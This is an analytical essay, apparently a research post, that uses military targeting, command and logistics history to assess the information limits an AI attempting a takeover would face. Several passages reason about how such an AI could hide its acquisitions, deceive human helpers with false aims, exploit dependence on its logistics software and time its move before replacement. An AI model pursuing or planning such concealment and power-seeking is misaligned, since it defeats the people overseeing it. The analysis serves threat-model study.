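The value of a faster system depends on how quickly the facts change. Suppose a fact changes at random, once every *T* on average, and someone last checked it a time *a* ago. Divide *a* into *m* short intervals. The chance of a change in any one of them is about *a*/(*mT*), so the chance of getting through all of them without a change is (1 − *a*/(*mT*))^*m*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

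exp(−*a*/*T*)

This is the earlier formula for a plan with many facts, applied to a single fact. If a unit moves every 6 hours on average, a report of its position is 85 per cent likely to still be true after one hour and 14 per cent likely after 12 hours. The table compares the unit's position with two facts that change more slowly. The values of *T* are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

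| Fact | Average time before it changes | Still true after 1 hour | After 12 hours | After 10 years | Oldest report that is 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a mobile unit | 6 hours | 85% | 14% | About 0% | 18 minutes |
| Position of a temporary supply dump | 10 days | 99.6% | 95% | About 0% | 12 hours |
| Use of a building | 50 years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 82% | 2.6 years |

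Adding accuracy to the model shows when a quick answer is better than a careful one. If an observer is initially right with probability *q*, the report is still true with probability *q* exp(−*a*/*T*) when someone acts on it. By the Pentagon's figures, an immediate identification by Maven is 60 per cent reliable. For the mobile unit, an analyst's identification falls from 84 to 60 per cent after about two hours, so Maven is the better choice if the analyst would take longer than that. For the building, the analyst's identification would remain more reliable than Maven's for nearly 17 years, so there is hardly ever a good reason to rush it.

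However, even records of slow-changing facts can produce many errors when an army uses enough of them. If an army targeted 1,000 buildings using ten-year-old records, about 180 of the records would be wrong under the table's assumption. Even if buildings changed use only once every 500 years on average, about 20 would be wrong.

The model leaves out an opponent's reactions. A unit that knows a drone has seen it will probably move at once, so the most recent report could be the one most likely to be wrong. The model also assumes that every check includes a new observation. If a reviewer only confirms that a database entry is complete, the entry looks up to date but its information is as old as before.

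### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the 2026 war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, while classes were in session. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. It was the war's deadliest reported strike, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026).

The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* describes its conversion into a school between 2013 and 2016. It was fenced off from the base and given three public entrances and a sports field, the watchtowers were removed, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The changes were visible in commercial satellite images, and the school had been online for years. But the US Defense Intelligence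 Agency still labelled the building as part of the base, and CENTCOM officers used that label when they prepared the strike.

At least one American analyst had noticed the changes to the building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the analyst recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The people choosing targets therefore had information from before the conversion, even though the US military held newer information from 2019.

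There were also more general warnings that the data was old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored these alerts for "expediency". The military also has an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

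Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the internal investigation in September. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists its main findings as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, too little time and heavy reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter post whose headline claims more than its text, adds some of Bloomberg's details. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official had reviewed the site. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added functions to Maven for re-examining the intelligence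 behind a target.

Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises a March Semafor report in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people rather than AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier US strikes on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and on misidentified people there in 2021. American aircraft also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures.

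These accounts are mostly compatible. People failed to update the record, and people cut the staff who might have caught the error. AI made it possible to assemble a very long list of targets quickly, and some staff apparently trusted it to do a check it wasn't doing. Without Maven, the wrong entry could still have led to the same strike, but a shorter list would have made this less likely and left more time for each target.

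A small team could have checked the list. The fence had been there for about ten years, and an analyst might need two hours to compare a building with recent images and a public map. At that rate, ten analysts working 40-hour weeks could check 1,000 targets in five weeks. The two-hour figure is a guess, but it suggests that the shortage of checking came more from decisions about staff and deadlines than from any limit on what the US military could find out.

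In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the mission rejected the idea that a strike on the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. That finding fits the reports of an outdated label, since officers who believed the building was military would have aimed at it. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the mission thought the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", and the US State Department said it didn't consider the report credible. Crust News also cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had decided to hold back its own findings until after the 3 November elections.

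Sources differ even on the number of dead. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats an early figure from the Iranian authorities, and YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives the UN mission's figure. The table lists the main counts.

| Deaths | Origin of the count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least 165 | Early reports | Just Security |
| At least 175 | Iranian authorities, March | Human Rights Watch |
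| 182: 168 children and 14 teachers | Iranian state media | The New Arab |
| More than 150, at least 123 of them children | Bloomberg's investigation, September | Erfan |
| At least 156 | UN mission, September | YAC News |
| 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers | Minab prosecutor's final count | Crust News |

The prosecutor's count is probably the best, because it came after the highest figures and lists the victims by category. It includes an unborn child.

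### A false report about a Chinese ship

The AI system passed on an existing error at Minab, but in the incident with the Chinese ship it apparently made a new one, hallucinating a nuclear cargo, according to CNN. The AI output prompted the alert, but people decided to act on it. The operation could have started a confrontation with China, but other people stopped it.

Fresher data wouldn't have prevented this error. In the model above, the report's age was close to zero, but *q*, the chance that it was right to begin with, was very low.

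AI can make such false alarms more common by letting an agency examine many more cases. Suppose an AI screens 10,000 ships, of which 10 carry something forbidden. It flags 99 per cent of the guilty ships and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. That produces about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only one alarm in 11 is real, even though the system is 99 per cent accurate. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever an agency is looking for something rare. Each alarm then needs to be checked against an independent source, such as an informant or an inspection, and AI has done much less to reduce the work those require.

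An AI planning a takeover would face the same problem when it looked for signs that someone had discovered it. Most of its alarms would be false, and reacting to them could give it away.

### Cheap prediction and the value of judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay anticipated much of this in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. As prediction gets easier, the things people use with it, data and judgment, become more valuable. Judgment here means deciding what matters and how bad each kind of mistake would be. They conclude that AI makes people more important in war, and that opponents will compete harder to control and corrupt data.

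Their argument sorts tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Clear judgment | Difficult judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Machines can decide | People decide with help from machines |
| **Poor data** | Automation is premature | People have to decide |

Maven's exercises fit the upper row, since the organisers had good data and knew what counted as a target. Minab looks like premature automation, because the rule of striking military sites seemed clear but the data about which sites were military was poor. The Chinese ship belongs in the lower right corner, because the evidence was bad and it was hard to weigh the danger of letting the cargo through against that of a clash with China. The Scud hunt shows the limits of prediction without data, since better software might have distinguished more launchers from fuel trucks but couldn't have detected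 one parked under a bridge.

An organisation may not invest more in something even when it becomes more valuable. The Pentagon expanded Maven while CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank to one person. By February 2026, the Pentagon's office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

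Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument may also become less accurate as AI improves, since they wrote before general-purpose language models were in wide use. Palantir is trying to automate part of the checking with its new functions, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might have caught the error at Minab with very little effort. Software could therefore greatly reduce the work of checking against *existing* records, although someone would still have to investigate the conflicts it found.

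Their point about judgment applies less well to takeover. They assume that a machine serves people's purposes, so people have to tell it what matters. An AI seeking power for itself would already know what it wanted, so it wouldn't need anyone to weigh the outcomes for it. It would still need good data and have to work out what people wanted.

### Strikes and political aims

The number of targets a force can hit does not reliably predict whether it will achieve its aims. An important aim of the Scud hunt was to keep Israel out of the war, because an Israeli attack on Iraq might have split the coalition. Israel stayed out, even though the hunt may not have destroyed a single launcher from the air. Israel's leaders could see that the coalition was making an effort, and American diplomacy and the delivery of Patriot air-defence missiles also helped.

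In 2003, by contrast, the US-led force that invaded Iraq had a very efficient targeting cell and took Baghdad in about three weeks. But the stockpiles of banned weapons that were the main public reason for the invasion didn't exist, and an insurgency continued for years. Faster targeting could not have corrected the mistakes about what weapons Iraq had and how Iraqis would respond to occupation.

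The result in Iran is less settled, but the 13,000 strikes evidently didn't end the conflict. According to the BBC's sources on the Pentagon's use of Claude, US forces were still operating against Iran in early October, more than seven months after the first attack. The White House count includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Those numbers measure damage, not whether it made Iran's leaders more willing to accept American terms.

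AI may help somewhat in interpreting an adversary's intentions. According to CSIS, a former Maven official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts do this. But no one has published a measure of how well they do it, or any result comparable to the reduction from 2,000 people to 20. Leaders conceal their intentions, and sometimes they haven't made up their minds, so there may be no intention to detect.

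### Which costs have fallen

AI has greatly reduced the work of looking through images, and software platforms such as Maven have done the same for combining data from systems that connect to them. Gathering the information is still hard, because someone has to put a sensor or an informant in the right place and opponents still hide. Each fact takes less work to check, but armies now act on many more facts, so the total amount of checking they ought to do may have risen. As far as anyone has shown, AI has helped least with understanding what people will do.

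An AI attempting a takeover by force wouldn't be held back by a shortage of analysts, since it could do the analysis itself. But it would depend on satellites, drones and informants that belong to other people, who could cut it off. It would also inherit any errors in their data. An AI that had trusted the target database in February 2026 would have believed that the school in Minab was a naval building.

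The change in staffing may matter more than the change in speed. Anyone who wanted to turn the 2003 targeting cell against its own government would have had to deceive or recruit many of its 2,000 members, and any of them might have noticed. A cell of 20 people who accept most of a system's suggestions has far fewer chances to notice. Maven can restrict what each user sees by role and clearance. This limits what any one person could misuse, but it also leaves fewer people able to see all the information and recognise that some of it is false.

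## How armies get by with less information

Armies won wars for centuries without anything like Maven, partly because their commanders organised them so that nobody needed a complete picture. In *Organization Design*, the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith (1974) built on the economist Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human thinking. He argued that the more uncertain a task is, the less its managers can decide in advance and the more information they have to exchange during the work. When that becomes more than they can handle, the organisation can either process more information or arrange to need less.

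Galbraith describes two ways of doing each. The military examples in the table are additions.

| Aim | Means | Military example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process more | Better systems for passing information up and down | Fighter Command's filter room | Equipment, staff and a risk of overload at the top |
| Process more | Direct contact between units, without going through a shared superior | Liaison officers in a neighbouring division | The time of skilled people |
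| Need less | Slack, such as spare time, stocks or people | A reserve that can go wherever trouble appears | Resources that mostly stand idle |
| Need less | Self-contained tasks | A division with its own artillery, engineers and trucks | Duplication |

Self-contained tasks can greatly reduce the need for coordination. If each of 12 units must coordinate with all the others, there are 66 pairs. If a commander divides them into four groups of three and gives each group everything it needs, only 12 pairs remain. But each group now needs its own engineers, and one group's engineers may have nothing to do while another group is waiting to cross a river.

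An organisation that does none of this ends up with slack anyway, because it finishes late or does the work badly. The military historian Martin van Creveld applied the same choice to armies in *Command in War* (1985) and thought no third option was conceivable.

### Prussia in 1866 and the United States in Vietnam

In 1858 Helmuth von Moltke, then acting chief of the Prussian General Staff, watched the staff's annual war games. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, he was appalled by how much paper officers used for their orders and how detailed the orders were. That December, Prussia's regent ordered his generals to oppose "premature intervention by superiors". Historian David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* treats this order as the origin of what English-speaking armies now call mission command, in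 which a commander tells subordinates the aim and lets them choose the method.

Prussia's war with Austria in 1866 was an early test. Moltke sent three armies into Bohemia by separate routes, and by the start of July his headquarters had lost track of the main Austrian force. On the evening of 2 July, scouts from Prince Friedrich Karl's army found it near Königgrätz, and the prince began preparing an attack on his own initiative. Moltke's main contribution that night was a single order, carried by riders, for the crown prince's army to join the battle at full strength. Friedrich Karl's troops spent the next morning fighting a larger army. The crown prince's men began to arrive around midday, and the Austrians lost. Moltke had needed very few messages, but he might have lost the battle if the order to the crown prince had not arrived.

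American commanders in Vietnam had far better communications and used them to supervise closely. By the 1960s an operator could connect a telephone call from the White House to a battalion commander in the bush, according to StrategyPage's *The Lessons Of Vietnam Forgotten* (2016). His brigade, division and corps commanders might also be circling overhead in helicopters, all offering advice or giving orders.

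During the Vietnam War, more reporting did not give senior American officials a clearer understanding of the war. From 1967, American advisers rated about 12,000 hamlets every month on 18 criteria, producing more than 200,000 ratings that a computer turned into grades. In January 1968 the system placed about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people in relatively secure areas. At the end of that month, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities. Officials had been citing the ratings as evidence that the war was going well, although the system was not designed to predict an offensive.

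The journalist Timothy Lee (2010) argues in *Knowledge Was Power in Vietnam* that good news reached the president easily while official channels systematically filtered out bad news. Presidents sometimes looked for other sources. In 1962 Kennedy asked Senator Mike Mansfield to visit Vietnam, and Mansfield came back with a gloomy report, but American involvement kept growing. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, advises checking regular reports with "directed telescopes", observers who report straight to the commander.

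According to the doctrine, every level of command also delays a report and distorts it a little. The doctrine suggests that one person can effectively command between three and seven subordinates, so a large army needs many levels. Suppose a headquarters directs 15,625 squads through commanders who each have five direct subordinates. A squad's report then passes upward six times (5⁶ = 15,625). If each pass is accurate 90 per cent of the time, 53 per cent of reports arrive intact. An AI system that could supervise 125 subordinates at once would need only two levels (125² = 15,625), and 81 per cent would arrive intact. A capable AI might therefore make central command work much better than any general has, although it would still receive any falsehoods the squads put in their reports.

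Prussia and Vietnam are hard to compare directly because Moltke had to find and defeat one army in a few weeks, whereas the Americans had to learn whom millions of villagers supported, which they wouldn't have learned by delegation alone. *Command in War worth another look* (Archambault, 2015) summarises van Creveld's view in the book as that technology is essentially neutral and commanders fail when they misunderstand its limits. More information leads to more specialised staff, who tend to draw decisions towards the centre, and successful commanders resist this.

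The hope that technology would remove the uncertainty persisted after Vietnam. In April 2003, the week Baghdad fell, McMaster's *Crack in the Foundation* (2003) criticised American plans for future forces for relying on an "unfounded assumption" that information technology would lift the fog of war. McMaster was then a lieutenant colonel and later became US national security adviser.

### What delegation requires, and what it costs

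Mission command works by reducing "the degree of certainty that we need", as *Command and Control Theory* puts it. A subordinate who knows the purpose of an attack can respond when the enemy isn't where expected, without describing the new situation to headquarters and waiting for an answer. The force also depends less on its radios, because people who share training and an outlook can cooperate while exchanging very little information.

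That shared outlook takes a long time to create. The Prussian regent issued his order in 1858, but the army did not clearly commit to the principle until its field manual of 1888, and officers were still arguing about it early in the next century. Critics of delegation feared that units acting on their own would fail to concentrate enough troops and firepower. Stahel considers this a reasonable concern, and some of what happened supports it. In August 1870, General Karl von Steinmetz marched his army into the path of a neighbouring one, contrary to Moltke's intentions, and helped bring on a costly battle that Moltke hadn't planned.

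Delegation also makes it hard to change a plan already under way, because subordinates keep pursuing the old aim until someone reaches them. In 1914 Moltke's nephew directed Germany's western armies from Koblenz and then Luxembourg, with poor radio and telegraph links. A gap opened between the two armies on his right wing as they approached Paris, and he had to send a staff officer by car to find out what was happening and, if necessary, arrange a retreat. *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, an essay on a specialist history website, argues that he needed either a permanent direct line to his army commanders or intermediate headquarters closer to them.

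German generals in the Second World War sometimes ignored the aim and did what they preferred, while claiming to follow their orders "to destroy the enemy". Stahel also connects decentralised command with heavy losses of officers, although he notes that a wider culture of taking risks and leading from the front contributed too. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, one panzer division reported that its infantry brigades had lost half their officers.

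Lower-ranking German officers used much less discretion than the army's reputation suggests. The historian Marco Sigg studied three divisions and found that better communications and commanders who stayed near the front left these officers little room for it. A German training document from 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. The three divisions were mostly defending, so they may not be typical, but the finding suggests that armies delegate partly because they can't communicate. An AI with reliable communications might have less reason to delegate, which would leave it worse off if it lost them.

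### Stocks in place of knowledge

An army can also supply itself without detailed information. Van Creveld's earlier book *Supplying War* (1977) describes how European armies fed and equipped themselves. For most of the period it covers, they took much of their food from the places they marched through. Their commanders needed to know roughly where the fertile, populated districts were, but not what was in each barn. But they had to keep moving, because their troops soon ate all the food in a district. Living off the land became much less useful once armies depended on ammunition and fuel, which villages couldn't provide.

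Detailed planning didn't solve the problem either. Allied staff spent many months calculating the supplies for the invasion of France in 1944. By mid-September the armies had reached positions the planners hadn't expected them to reach until the following May, and they were running short of fuel because there wasn't enough transport to carry it forward from the stocks in Normandy.

Businesses and armies use a simple formula to decide how much to keep in reserve for unexpected demand:

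safety stock = *z* × *s* × √*L*

Here *s* is the typical error in forecasting one day's demand (its standard deviation), *L* is the number of days new supplies take to arrive, and *z* sets the level of protection. If the errors on different days are independent, their variances add, so the error over *L* days has a variance of *Ls*² and a standard deviation of *s*√*L*. If the errors are also normally distributed, setting *z* to 1.65 means demand exceeds the forecast plus the extra stock only 5 per cent of the time. At that level, a depot whose daily forecasts are typically off by 100 tonnes, and which waits 9 days for supplies, needs 1.65 × 100 × 3 = 495 tonnes on top of what it expects to use.

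The table changes one thing at a time. The last row uses a longer version of the formula, *z*√(*Ls*² + *d*²*t*²), where *d* is average daily demand and *t* is the typical variation in delivery time.

| Situation | Safety stock needed |
|---|---|
| Original case | 495 tonnes |
| Forecast error halved to 50 tonnes | 248 tonnes |
| Supplies arrive in 4 days | 330 tonnes |
| 99.9 per cent protection (*z* = 3.09) | 927 tonnes |
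| Every day's error goes the same way, as in an unexpected offensive | 1,485 tonnes |
| Delivery time varies by 2 days, with average demand of 1,000 tonnes a day | 3,337 tonnes |

In this example, halving the forecast error reduces the stock needed by about 248 tonnes. A planner who can't improve the forecast can get the same protection by holding that much more stock. But uncertainty about when supplies will arrive raises the stock needed to nearly seven times the original amount, which suggests that an army should worry at least as much about tracking its own deliveries as about predicting the fighting.

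### Forty thousand containers

Before the 1991 Gulf War, US forces built up very large stocks because they expected a long ground war. They sent about 500,000 people and unloaded 576 ships and about 10,000 aircraft, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors. The ground war ended within 100 hours, and US forces sent much of the material home unused.

Many containers arrived with paperwork that described their contents only as "general cargo", so port staff had to open them to learn what was inside and where it should go. This slowed the ports so much that new containers buried the earlier ones. Army aviation units reported a shortage of important spare parts, while the managers of those parts insisted there were plenty in the region. Units that hadn't received their supplies ordered them again, and some took supplies meant for others without signing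 for them. Late fees on leased containers alone could exceed $150 million.

GAO's *Defense Inventory* (1999) reports that staff couldn't readily identify the contents of more than half of the 40,000 large containers. A senior Army logistics official estimated that better tracking could have saved $2 billion.

The coalition still won easily, so a rich enough army can win despite a great deal of ignorance. But stocks help only if someone can find them when they're needed. The parts that the aviation units lacked were already in the region, and ordering more of them added to the pile. With larger stocks, an army needs to know less about future demand but more about what it already owns.

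The Pentagon found this second kind of knowledge surprisingly hard to get. In 1972 it set a goal of having better information about its inventories by 1980, and missed it. After the Gulf War it aimed for complete visibility by 1995, missed that too, and moved the target to 2004. In 1999 it reported that managers could track 94 per cent of their spare parts, clothing and medical supplies in storage. GAO objected that this figure left out goods in transit, which had caused much of the trouble in the Gulf, and didn't reflect whether the data was accurate or up to date. One official said some sites had installed the tracking system but didn't use it because nobody had explained what it was for.

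An AI would probably be very good at this kind of bookkeeping, provided someone had recorded what went into each container.

### Copies of an AI as subordinates

Copies of one AI model would start with much of what mission command requires. An army spends years training officers to think alike, whereas copies of a trained model begin with the same skills and habits. If they also had the same aims, one copy could give another a task in a single sentence and expect it to fill in the details much as the first would have.

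However, copies don't automatically share what each has seen, so they would still need to communicate. At Königgrätz, a perfect copy of Moltke commanding the crown prince's army would still have needed the message about where the Austrians were.

The copies' aims might also differ in practice. If each copy wants to keep *itself* running, they want different things, even though their goals would be described in identical words. They share an aim if they all want a particular result in the world, such as control of a ministry. Even then, copies that had worked separately for months, with different instructions and records, might come to disagree about what that aim required.

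Shared errors could be more dangerous than disagreements. Suppose 100 agents each carry out part of a plan and have a 10 per cent chance of making a serious mistake, and the plan can still succeed with up to 20 such mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of more than 20 is less than one in a thousand. If the agents are copies that all make the same mistake in the same circumstances, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 make it together, though the average number of mistakes is still ten. The risk with real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they would face different situations. An AI could reduce this risk by using several different models, but they would be less likely to share its aims.

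Mission command would be harder to use with human helpers, because it requires telling subordinates the aim, and an AI planning a takeover could seldom do that. People who don't know the real aim can't use their judgment to further it, so the AI would have to give them detailed instructions and keep checking what happened, which takes more information. It could give them a false aim, but in an unforeseen situation they would then do what suited the false aim. Cortés could safely leave a great deal to his allies because they also wanted to defeat the Aztecs. An AI could do the same with people whose goals overlapped with its own, for as long as the overlap lasted.

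### Giving an AI only the aim

Some military writers expect armies to delegate almost everything to AI. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements, once it can do every cognitive task as well as people can. Lacey expects this by 2035 even on a pessimistic timeline, and thinks any country that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose. People would still contribute the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose, and they would need a deep understanding of war.

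This is mission command with an AI as the subordinate. The human commander would need to know much less, but the army would have to give the AI enough current information to run the whole campaign. The shared aims that Prussia tried to develop through decades of training would have to come from alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lacey's comparison of human-level AI with superintelligence assumes that such systems "remain aligned". If they didn't, a broad statement of intent would give them cover, as the order to destroy the enemy did for German generals. Officers who saw only the results might not be able to tell whether the AI was showing bold initiative or pursuing some other aim.

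Lacey's prediction depends on forecasts by the heads of AI companies and on armies being willing to replace their equipment and procedures quickly. Steckler's examples give reason to doubt that willingness. But Lacey's argument about competition, which resembles those of MIRI's essay and Cotra, doesn't depend on the date.

*The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) imagined a more centralised future, in which an AI takes over central decision-making for whole organisations or even societies. Zweibelson thought this was decades, if not centuries, away. The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a single decision-making authority at the highest level. In Galbraith's terms, a singleton would process more information, while Lacey's commanders would arrange to need less. The two arrangements could exist in the same army, since an AI that ran a campaign for Lacey's commanders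 might still centralise everything beneath them.

### Reserves that others might notice

An AI could also use slack, such as money, computing capacity or spare equipment. Money is especially useful to a planner who can't predict what will be needed, because it can buy many things at short notice. But the AI would have to acquire its reserves first, and people might notice. Being noticed would do more harm to an AI plotting in secret than it did to the coalition in the Gulf. The coalition's build-up took months and Iraq could hardly have missed it, but the coalition was strong enough to win anyway and hoped the threat would persuade Iraq to leave Kuwait.

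A margin that makes sense for an army in the open may not make sense for anyone acting in secret, because each extra acquisition adds a risk of exposure. Suppose a plan requires 20 acquisitions, each with a 1 per cent chance of attracting attention that ruins the plan. The chance of escaping notice is 82 per cent (0.99²⁰). If the plan then works 60 per cent of the time, its overall chance of success is 49 per cent. Doubling the acquisitions might raise the 60 per cent to 70, but the chance of escaping notice would fall to 67 per cent and the overall chance to 47 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a bigger improvement or a smaller risk of exposure could reverse the result.

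An AI that already managed an army's supplies wouldn't have this problem, because the stocks would exist before it planned anything. It would also have more influence if the army kept less in reserve, because the army would have less time to find another way to order supplies if the software that arranges deliveries had to be switched off. A depot with 30 days of supplies would have 30 days to do this, while one that depended on tomorrow's delivery would have one day. In the 1990s the Pentagon was trying to move from "just-in-case" stocks to "just-in-time" deliveries, which require prompt and accurate information about what is where.

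Time can also serve as slack. A planner who can wait may learn by watching others, and can hold off until several uncertain things happen to turn out well. Waiting doesn't require buying anything, but the opportunity may pass, and an AI whose developer expects to replace it within a year may not have much time to spare.

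## Whether frequent correction can replace prediction

A planner can also get by with less knowledge by using feedback, that is, by acting, observing the result and correcting the next action. A driver steers by watching the road, without predicting every bend and gust of wind before setting out. If an AI could take power this way, the limits on long-range prediction that Barak and Edelman describe would matter much less. How well correction works depends on how fast errors grow and whether the AI can see them and act in time.

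### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses pinball to argue that some predictions are beyond any intelligence. In its simplified game, a ball moves without friction among three disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gap between any two is 5 centimetres. The player's goal is to keep the ball bouncing between them as long as possible.

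Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *e* apart. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces slightly different directions at the two points where they hit. These directions differ by at least *e*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius, and reflection doubles the difference. After travelling the distance *L* to the next disk, the balls are at least 2*Le*/*R* apart. With *L* = 5 and *R* = 2, that is 5*e*, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by about five.

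If the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than a disk's radius, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents the player from doing much better, because fixing the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain. Better instruments add little even before that limit. A player who knows the position to within a thousandth of a millimetre loses track of the ball at the seventh bounce, so measuring 10,000 times more precisely gains only five bounces.

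Systems in which uncertainty grows exponentially like this are called chaotic. The usual example is the weather, and Barak and Edelman compare strategy to it. Heninger and Johnson (2023) say in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that weather simulations are useful for up to about ten days. Neurons can also behave chaotically. AI Impacts estimates in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that, where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching it within about a second. An AI therefore couldn't reliably manipulate people by simulating their brains and testing sentences on the simulation, though it could still use rules of thumb about how people behave.

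The argument is strong against takeover stories in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, and a chain of such effects ends with the AI possessing advanced factories. AI Impacts calls this sort of plan "ridiculous" because an unpredictable system somewhere along the chain would break it. However, the proof concerns a ball that nobody touches after launch, so it does not cover plans that the AI can correct along the way.

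### Keeping the ball where it is predictable

Professional pinball players mostly avoid the disks. As AI Impacts acknowledges, they catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They repeat this short, predictable shot many times, so they never need to know where the ball would be after 12 bounces.

Critics think this concession undermines the whole argument, because a limit on predicting an untouched ball implies no particular limit on a player's score. They also object that the same argument would imply that people, who can't predict chaotic systems either, couldn't have built cities or sent spacecraft to other planets. To show that chaos protects humanity, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the exploitable regularities in the world.

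Engineers also control some unstable systems by acting quickly rather than predicting. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within a fraction of a second, but fast, fairly simple magnetic controls can hold it in place. An upright pendulum normally falls over, but it will stay up without a sensor if a motor vibrates its pivot fast enough. A player who cared only about the score could also cheat, for instance by moving the ball with a magnet.

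These replies are right that unpredictability doesn't rule out control, but they all assume that the controller can act on the system while it is running. A player can do nothing while the ball is among the disks. If the player could nudge the ball after every bounce, measuring its position to within a fifth of a millimetre each time would be enough to keep it within a millimetre of its intended path. An AI that could only make a remark and wait would be in the player's actual position, but one that sent a ministry's instructions every morning could make corrections.

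AI Impacts thinks chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, which supports part of Barak and Edelman's argument, but it doesn't conclude that people would be safe. Many things that people predict badly aren't chaotic, and AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

### When short forecasts are enough

Economists have studied how much long-range prediction is worth to someone who can keep adjusting. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2021, model a decision-maker who picks a number in every period, such as a firm's output or a tax rate. The best choice changes over time. The decision-maker loses half the squared distance from it, and also pays a cost for changing course:

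adjustment cost = ½ × *α* × (change)²

The penalty for a change grows with the square of its size, so one large change is penalized more than several small ones with the same total. Early warning therefore has some value, because it lets the decision-maker adjust gradually. In every period, the decision-maker receives new forecasts of all future periods.

The best policy is a weighted average of the current position and the expected best choices for this and every later period. The table gives the weights for two values of *α*, calculated from Millner and Heyen's formula with future losses discounted by 5 per cent a period. Millner and Heyen regard *α* = 3 as fairly high, because the decision-maker then responds to less than about a tenth of the variation in the best choice.

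| What the new choice depends on | Weight if *α* = 1 | Weight if *α* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The current position | 39% | 58% |
| Expected best choice this period | 39% | 19% |
| Expected best choices in the next four periods | 22% | 21% |
| Everything after that | 0.4% | 2% |

Higher adjustment costs make the decision-maker adjust less, but hardly increase the weight on the distant future. When Millner and Heyen had the decision-maker divide a fixed amount of forecasting precision among different horizons, most went to forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little to those beyond ten, even when adjustment costs were very high. An event ten periods away will eventually be one period away, and the decision-maker can then use a good short-range forecast to correct the earlier mistake.

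The result applies best to decisions that can be revised. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (American Economic Association, 2021) contrasts these with planting a crop, where a farmer has one chance to choose correctly and must accept the weather that follows. Preparations for a takeover may be mostly adjustable, but starting to seize power is more like planting, because the AI can't take back the attempt once people have seen it.

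Two other assumptions in the model limit the comparison. The first is that a mistake of a given size always does the same harm, so no single error is fatal. The second is that the surroundings change independently of what the decision-maker does. Millner and Heyen accept that the second assumption suits firms and individuals better than large actors who alter their own environment. An AI taking over a country would be such an actor, and its opponents would adapt to each move.

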